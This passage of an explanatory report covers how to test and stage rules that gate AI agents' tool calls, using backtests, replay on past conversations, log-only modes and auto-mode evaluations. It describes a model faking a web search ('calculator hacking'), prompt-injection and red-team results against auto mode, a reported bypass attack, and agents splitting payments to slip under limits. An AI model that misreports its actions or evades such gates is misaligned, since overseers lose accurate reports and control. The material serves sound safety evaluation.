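The weight *w* runs from 0 to 1 and should fall when the AI becomes less reliable. Dixon checked that it does by degrading the AI's evidence by known amounts. In a scenario where the AI's reliability broke down, the largest fall from an earlier peak was about 35 percent with the AI alone, 12.5 percent with the rule, and 11.8 percent with the existing method alone. These figures summarise 500 simulated runs.

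Such a test is useful because the analyst knows exactly what she changed, but some of Dixon's results follow from how he designed the test. When he varied only the AI's stated confidence, the rule's decisions didn't change. He had already proved that they couldn't, because confidence alone doesn't enter the calculation, so this test checks the software more than the rule.

Dixon also compared his rule with five simpler ones, using a score that rewards much the same things his rule tries to maximise. His rule came first in three of the four scenarios. In the fourth, where the AI was always poor, a simpler rule that quickly fell back on the existing method did slightly better. When he ranked the rules by return relative to risk, his rule's average rank was no better than that of a simple threshold on the AI's stated confidence.

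An altered log shows only how a rule responds to changes the analyst thought of, at the frequency she picked. Changing one field also leaves out other things that would change with it. For example, other companies' agents might send hundreds of invoices in a minute or demand payment before doing any work. Relabelling last year's translation bills as agent payments wouldn't reproduce either of these.

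### New models on old conversations

A company that is about to replace a model can test the new one on the old one's past work. OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this with ChatGPT conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They kept each conversation up to a user's message, removed the old model's reply and everything after it, and had the new model write the next reply. They then counted how often the new replies contained each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and compared those forecasts with the rates after release. This method changes the model and keeps the rules the same, unlike a rerun from a saved state.

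The forecasts in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) had a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might have been forecast as 15. When the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by at least that factor between models, the forecast got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

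The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the live one. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

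Calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, is also the best argument for the method. In a retrospective test, the researchers found that running GPT-5.1 on its predecessor's conversations would have revealed the behaviour before release. Running a new model on old requests can therefore reveal behaviour that the old log doesn't contain, although this is only one example and the behaviour was fairly common.

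A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of a million. New kinds of failure are even harder to notice. When Williams and colleagues looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 replies after GPT-5.4's release, they assumed they would notice any kind that occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. Under those assumptions, they could rule out only kinds more common than about 1 in 35,000. The rule of three would give 1 in 233,000, but it assumes that a single case is enough to notice a new kind.

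Agents add another difficulty because their commands need something to act on. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the results of its tool calls. To make these realistic, they gave the second model the original run, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool results and read-only access to network services. When a third model tried to tell real runs from simulated ones, it picked the simulated run 49.5 percent of the time, about as often as by guessing. But the original run is less helpful when the new model acts very differently.

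The invented company could use the same approach by running its new agent on last year's invoices in a test copy of the payment system, then applying its rules to the payments the agent proposes. This would deal with the change of model, but the test wouldn't include an invoice from another company's agent, because the method only covers the kinds of request people have already made. Williams and colleagues warn that new tools, a more capable model or world events can change what users ask for.

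### Whether backtests favour rules against past harms

If a company adopts only the rules that pass a harm prediction, it will guard only against harms it has already suffered. For example, a rule against fraud between agents can't pass a prediction that it will catch 80 percent of such frauds in the log if the log contains none. This bias is worst when agents are gaining new abilities quickly, because the log then resembles the future least.

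This is a sound objection to requiring every rule to pass the same test, but it makes more sense to ask for different evidence than for none. If rules against new harms needed no evidence, anyone could avoid a backtest by calling a harm unprecedented, and the company would collect rules that no one could refute with logs.

For a rule that affects ordinary work, the manager can compare its measured cost with the loss it is supposed to prevent. Suppose each of the hourly limit's 14 false alarms takes $30 of a reviewer's time. Suppose also that a runaway agent could empty an $80,000 account, and the limit would stop it at $20,000.

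```
yearly cost of the rule:           14 × $30              =  $420
loss prevented in one incident:    $80,000 − $20,000     =  $60,000
yearly chance needed to justify it:   420 / 60,000       =  0.7 percent
```

The rule is worth having if the chance of a runaway agent is above 0.7 percent a year. The log, which covers about 250 working days without a runaway, is too short to show whether it is. By the rule of three, the daily rate is probably below 1.2 percent, which could still mean three runaways a year. Showing that the yearly chance is below 0.7 percent would take more than 400 years of records without a runaway. The manager has to base her estimate on other evidence, such as known faults in the software or incidents at other companies.

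For the rule on payments between agents, she can set a pass mark before anyone runs the constructed cases. She might require the rule to stop at least 45 of 50 fraudulent payments and no more than 5 of 50 honest ones. The rule can still fail that test, but passing it wouldn't show how much real fraud the rule will prevent.

Since nobody has measured the benefit, the rule should also have an expiry date and a review before then. Six months might be enough for this one, because by then the log should contain real payments between agents, and the manager can run an ordinary backtest. Along with the number of frauds the rule stopped, the reviewers should look at how many payments agents made, how many honest ones the rule held, and what has gone wrong at other companies. They need this information because a count of zero frauds stopped could mean that nobody attempted fraud, that the rule deterred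 it, or that the rule missed it.

An expiry date can lead a committee to drop a useful rule too early. If a disaster strikes once in 20 years on average, about 95 percent of years will pass without one, so a committee that judges the rule by last year's events will probably let it expire. If a rule imposes little burden and guards against a loss that the company couldn't survive, reviewers should renew it unless someone gives a good reason not to. They should let a burdensome rule lapse unless someone makes a fresh case for keeping it.

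## From replay to enforcement: log-only trials and staged rollout

The invented company's payment rule failed its harm prediction, so the manager has to rewrite it before going further. Suppose her revised rule keeps the $2,500 limit for every payee and also holds payments over $1,000 to a new payee or bank account. It passes a backtest on a fresh quarter of payments, and the replay predicts 20 held payments a month, up from about 3.

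The company could now switch the rule on everywhere or introduce it in stages. In log-only mode, the gate applies the proposed rule to live tool calls and records the decisions without enforcing them.

| Stage | What it reveals | Who is exposed to risk | Limit of the previous stage that it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | How the rule decides on past actions | Nobody | (Starting point) |
| Log-only mode | How it decides on current actions, using the facts the gate has at that moment | Few people, though the rule can overload the gate, and harm it would stop still happens | The log may be out of date |
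| Enforcement on a small share of traffic | What agents and staff do after a stop | The suppliers and staff in that share | Nobody has had to react to the rule |
| Full enforcement | The whole workload, and evasion once the rule covers everyone | Everyone | The share is small, and people can send work round it |

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, puts the stages in the same order for software that controls networks. The small share need not be random. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) suggests enforcing a rule first on kinds of action the company understands well, and leaving ambiguous kinds to human review.

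Log-only mode still can't show how anyone reacts to a refusal. If the revised rule would hold an $1,800 payment to a new supplier, the gate logs the hold but lets the payment go out, so the manager doesn't learn whether the agent would have split it into smaller payments. Microsoft's report-only mode for sign-in rules has the same gap. Microsoft explains that this mode records when a user would have had to pass an extra identity check but doesn't ask for the check. An administrator can count the users who would have been affected but can't tell how many would have failed the check or given up.

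Log-only mode also carries risk, because the gate still has to run the rule. In July 2019, the internet company Cloudflare released new firewall rules in a mode that only logged matches. One rule contained a badly written search pattern that used up all the processing power on Cloudflare's machines worldwide, and traffic fell by as much as 82 percent.

### Amazon's log-only setting

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells a gate that checks agents' tool calls against rules stored outside the agent's code. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced its general release in March 2026. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains how to try a rule on live calls:

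1. An administrator creates the rule and sets its mode to LOG_ONLY. If she forgets, the rule is ACTIVE by default and takes effect within seconds.
2. When an agent proposes a tool call, the service evaluates both the active rules and the log-only ones.
3. Only the active rules determine the decision. The call goes ahead if at least one of them permits it and none forbids it.
4. The service records which log-only rules matched the call. It also reports a "decision flip" for each one that would have changed the decision if it had been active.
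5. If the results look right, the administrator changes the mode to ACTIVE. She can change it back later without deleting the rule.

Not every match is a flip. In the invented company, a $4,000 payment to a new payee would match the revised rule but wouldn't be a flip, because the current rule already stops it. A $1,400 payment to a new payee would be both. AWS treats zero flips over a sustained period as a sign that activating the rule won't block current traffic. But a rule with a mistake in its wording could also produce zero flips, so the manager should test the rule on a made-up payment before activating it, as she would after a replay that found nothing.

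The setting tests what happens when a company adds a rule, not when it removes one. The manager's original proposal would have replaced the $2,500 limit. If that limit forbade large payments and stayed active during the trial, it would still block the 10 payments that her proposal would newly allow. She would see the newly stopped payments as flips, but she would need a replay to find the newly allowed ones.

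AWS evaluates each log-only rule with the active rules but without the other log-only rules, so a trial can miss interactions between them. Suppose one log-only rule permits the agent to buy services and another forbids purchases over $200. A $300 service purchase that no active rule permits would count as a flip for the first rule, although it would stay blocked if the company activated both.

A second control, for the whole set of rules, also has a LOG_ONLY setting, which stops the gate from enforcing any rule, including active ones. An administrator who confuses the two would switch off the company's existing protection while thinking she was testing one new rule.

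For rules that act on a risk score, AWS suggests collecting scores for days or weeks and labelling a sample of high, medium and low ones before choosing a threshold. Testing that threshold would then require fresh traffic.

### The case for auto mode as the default

Anthropic gave unusually detailed evidence in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code on several plans. In auto mode, a classifier decides on commands that would otherwise need the user's permission, so Anthropic compared auto mode with users who approve commands themselves.

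A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never actually run. Anthropic also checked whether auto mode would block the same commands. The full breakdown follows from the totals it published:

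| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 89 percent. Asking the testers in addition to using auto mode would have caught only six more dangerous commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

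The testers had less to lose than people working on their own code, so the 13.6 percent may be too low for real users. The swapped commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas Ji and colleagues found that auto mode missed most of the harmful actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks. Because every swapped command was dangerous, the comparison doesn't measure how much harmless work auto mode would block.

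Anthropic's other comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode.

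These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose, for illustration, that the safety systems flagged 1 percent of manual sessions and 3 percent of auto mode sessions. Serious harm would have occurred in at least 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and at least 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, so manual sessions would look slightly safer. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

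Anthropic sells Claude Code, commissioned or ran these tests, and chose what to compare auto mode with. It reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests, which makes the average user an easy standard to beat. Apollo Research, an outside firm, showed Anthropic attacks that had worked, then tested the classifier again after Anthropic strengthened it, using further attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. Another outside firm, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 scenarios ten times each against three Claude models running auto mode. All were prompt injections, which hide malicious instructions in material the agent reads, and none succeeded. If repeated attempts at one scenario tend to end the same way, the true success rate on such scenarios could still be as high as about 4 percent, by the rule of three.

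Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, responded the next day. He accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve commands, but pointed out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands would still have got through. He wanted more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection, and preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Later that month, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), he reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack, which Rehberger claimed worked 80 percent of the time.

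Anthropic made auto mode the default in stages, starting with new sessions on individual and team plans. Business customers could still choose whether to turn it on at that point. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, with a few exceptions such as the configuration for health data.

### Fixing the decision beforehand

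Like the predictions for a backtest, the conditions for adopting a rule have to come before the trial. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, sets out a formal way to decide beforehand. His subject is changes that agents propose to their own prompts and tools, but the conditions also suit rules. Before the test, the company freezes the proposed version and fixes two kinds of margin:

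```
for at least one main goal:       improvement  ≥  δ   (smallest gain worth having)
for every protected ability:      loss         ≤  ε   (largest loss it will accept)
```

The version must also pass every mandatory check, such as limits on data access, however well it scores otherwise. It then goes through a limited live trial before the company adopts it. The scheme is theoretical, and Lonkar has not tried it on a real agent.

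Lonkar measures losses against a fixed reference version instead of the latest one, because small losses add up. If each new rule at the invented company is allowed to delay 1 percent more genuine payments than the rules before it, ten rules could delay 10 percent, even though each one passed its own test.

For her revised rule, the manager might set these conditions:

- **Harm ceiling.** At most 10 fraudulent payments in every 10,000 go out without a human seeing them.
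- **Floor for completed work.** The company still pays at least 95 percent of genuine invoices by their due date.
- **Stop condition.** If that share falls below 90 percent in any week of the live trial, the old rule returns.

No single stage can test all of them. Suppose the company enforces the rule for a tenth of its payees for three months. At 10,000 payments a year, that covers about 250 payments. The gate would hold about six of the 250, and perhaps one of the 250 would be fraudulent. The manager could learn whether the agent splits payments, whether staff use a company card instead, and whether invoices get paid on time. She would have to judge the harm ceiling mainly on the backtest and the log-only trial. She should choose the tenth by payee, so that the rule covers every invoice from a given supplier.

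The rollout conditions should also account for reviewers' time. *VeriWeave Govern* warns that if a rule sends people too many low-risk cases, they may approve them mechanically or bypass the gate. Stopping a rollout also requires a tested way to restore the old rule. AWS's *Testing, evaluation, and validation frameworks* notes that teams that never rehearse a rollback tend to discover missing permissions or mismatched versions during their first real incident.

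### Who chooses the records and the labels

Whoever proposes a rule usually wants it to pass, and can tilt the test without falsifying anything.

| Choice | How a proposer could tilt it (invented examples) | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Log period | Pick the months with the fraud campaign that inspired the rule | Someone else fixes the dates before the replay |
| Labels | Mark doubtful payments as fraud if the rule held them | The labeller doesn't see the gate's decisions |
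| Measure of harm | Count frauds when the rule misses a few very large ones | Report both the number and the money |
| Stopped runs | Assume that no harm follows a stop | Agree on the value beforehand and show the worst case |
| Length of the trial | End it after a good week | Set the end date in advance |

How the past cases are labeled may matter most. The manager's original rule caught 30 of 50 known frauds and raised 90 false alarms. If she relabeled 50 of those false alarms as attempted fraud, the rule would have caught 80 of 100 frauds, which was her target. She could do this in good faith, because many of the 50 might be arguable cases, such as an invoice with a missing order number.

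*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate at Uber that checks whether requests to customer-facing agents fall within each agent's job. Software suggests changes to the rules, but it can't alter labels, approve its own suggestions or change the live rules. A separate model labels real requests without seeing the gate's decisions. People then check the cases where the model and the gate disagree, along with a sample of those where they agree. Every new version needs independent human approval before it goes live. Pal and colleagues also warn that a disagreement between the trial rule and the current one isn't in itself an error, since either could be right.

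At PayPal, a gateway controls which AI models staff can use and how much they can spend. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody can approve their own change to a business unit's spending limits. An approval can also be limited to the exact text the reviewer read, which prevents someone from getting a mild rule approved and then editing it. Both accounts come from the companies' own staff, who describe the procedures but don't measure whether they prevent biased tests.

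A reviewer who reports to the same head of payments may want the same result as the proposer. Publication lets people with other interests check the work, as Willison and Rehberger did with auto mode. The company in the example shouldn't publish its $1,000 limit, because fraudsters would read it too. It could instead give its auditors the full plan before the trial and all the results afterwards, including results for rules that failed.

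### Rules that cannot wait

Some rules are too urgent to go through the full sequence of log-only trial and staged rollout. If twelve fake invoices arrive in one morning, all naming accounts at the same small bank, the manager can't spend three months on a log-only trial before holding payments to that bank, because the delay would do more harm than a bad rule would.

She can enforce the rule that afternoon and test it while it is in force. A quick replay over last year's payments would show how many genuine suppliers use the bank. The rule should hold payments for human review instead of refusing them, so that genuine payments can be released and each review adds a label. It should lapse after, say, 30 days unless someone other than the manager confirms that it meets the usual conditions. Automatic lapse suits an attack already under way because such an attack will usually produce more cases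 within weeks.

Cloudflare's outage shows the danger of letting rules skip a gradual rollout. Willison explains in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* that the company's firewall rules bypassed most of its rollout stages so that it could respond quickly to new threats. But the rule that caused the outage was in log-only mode and would not have blocked any attacks, so deploying it everywhere at once gave Cloudflare no protection. Even an urgent rule can run on a few machines for some minutes before it is deployed everywhere.

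People may also call a rule urgent to avoid testing it. The company should count its emergency rules and renew one only after its test is complete. If half of all new rules are emergency rules, either the company is under constant attack or its ordinary procedure is too slow.

### When to test again

AWS names changes to prompts, tools and models as common causes of faults that reach users before anyone notices. The rule needs to be tested again after each of these changes, and after any language model that applies it is updated to a new version.

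The remaining trigger for a retest is a monthly count of live stops far from the prediction. The replay predicted 20 held payments a month. If that rate is right, the count will fall between 12 and 29 in about 96 percent of months. If the manager retested whenever it fell outside that range, she would have about a 40 percent chance of at least one false alert in a year. Widening the range to 7 to 33 reduces that chance to about 3 percent, but a moderate change could then go unnoticed for months, so she should also compare the yearly total with the predicted 240.

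An unusual count should lead to an investigation rather than an automatic rule change. At Uber, signals such as new attacks or confirmed errors start a review but never alter the live rules by themselves. The old rule can normally stay in force during the new test. If it is blocking much legitimate work, the company can return it to log-only mode, but anything it was blocking will then go through.
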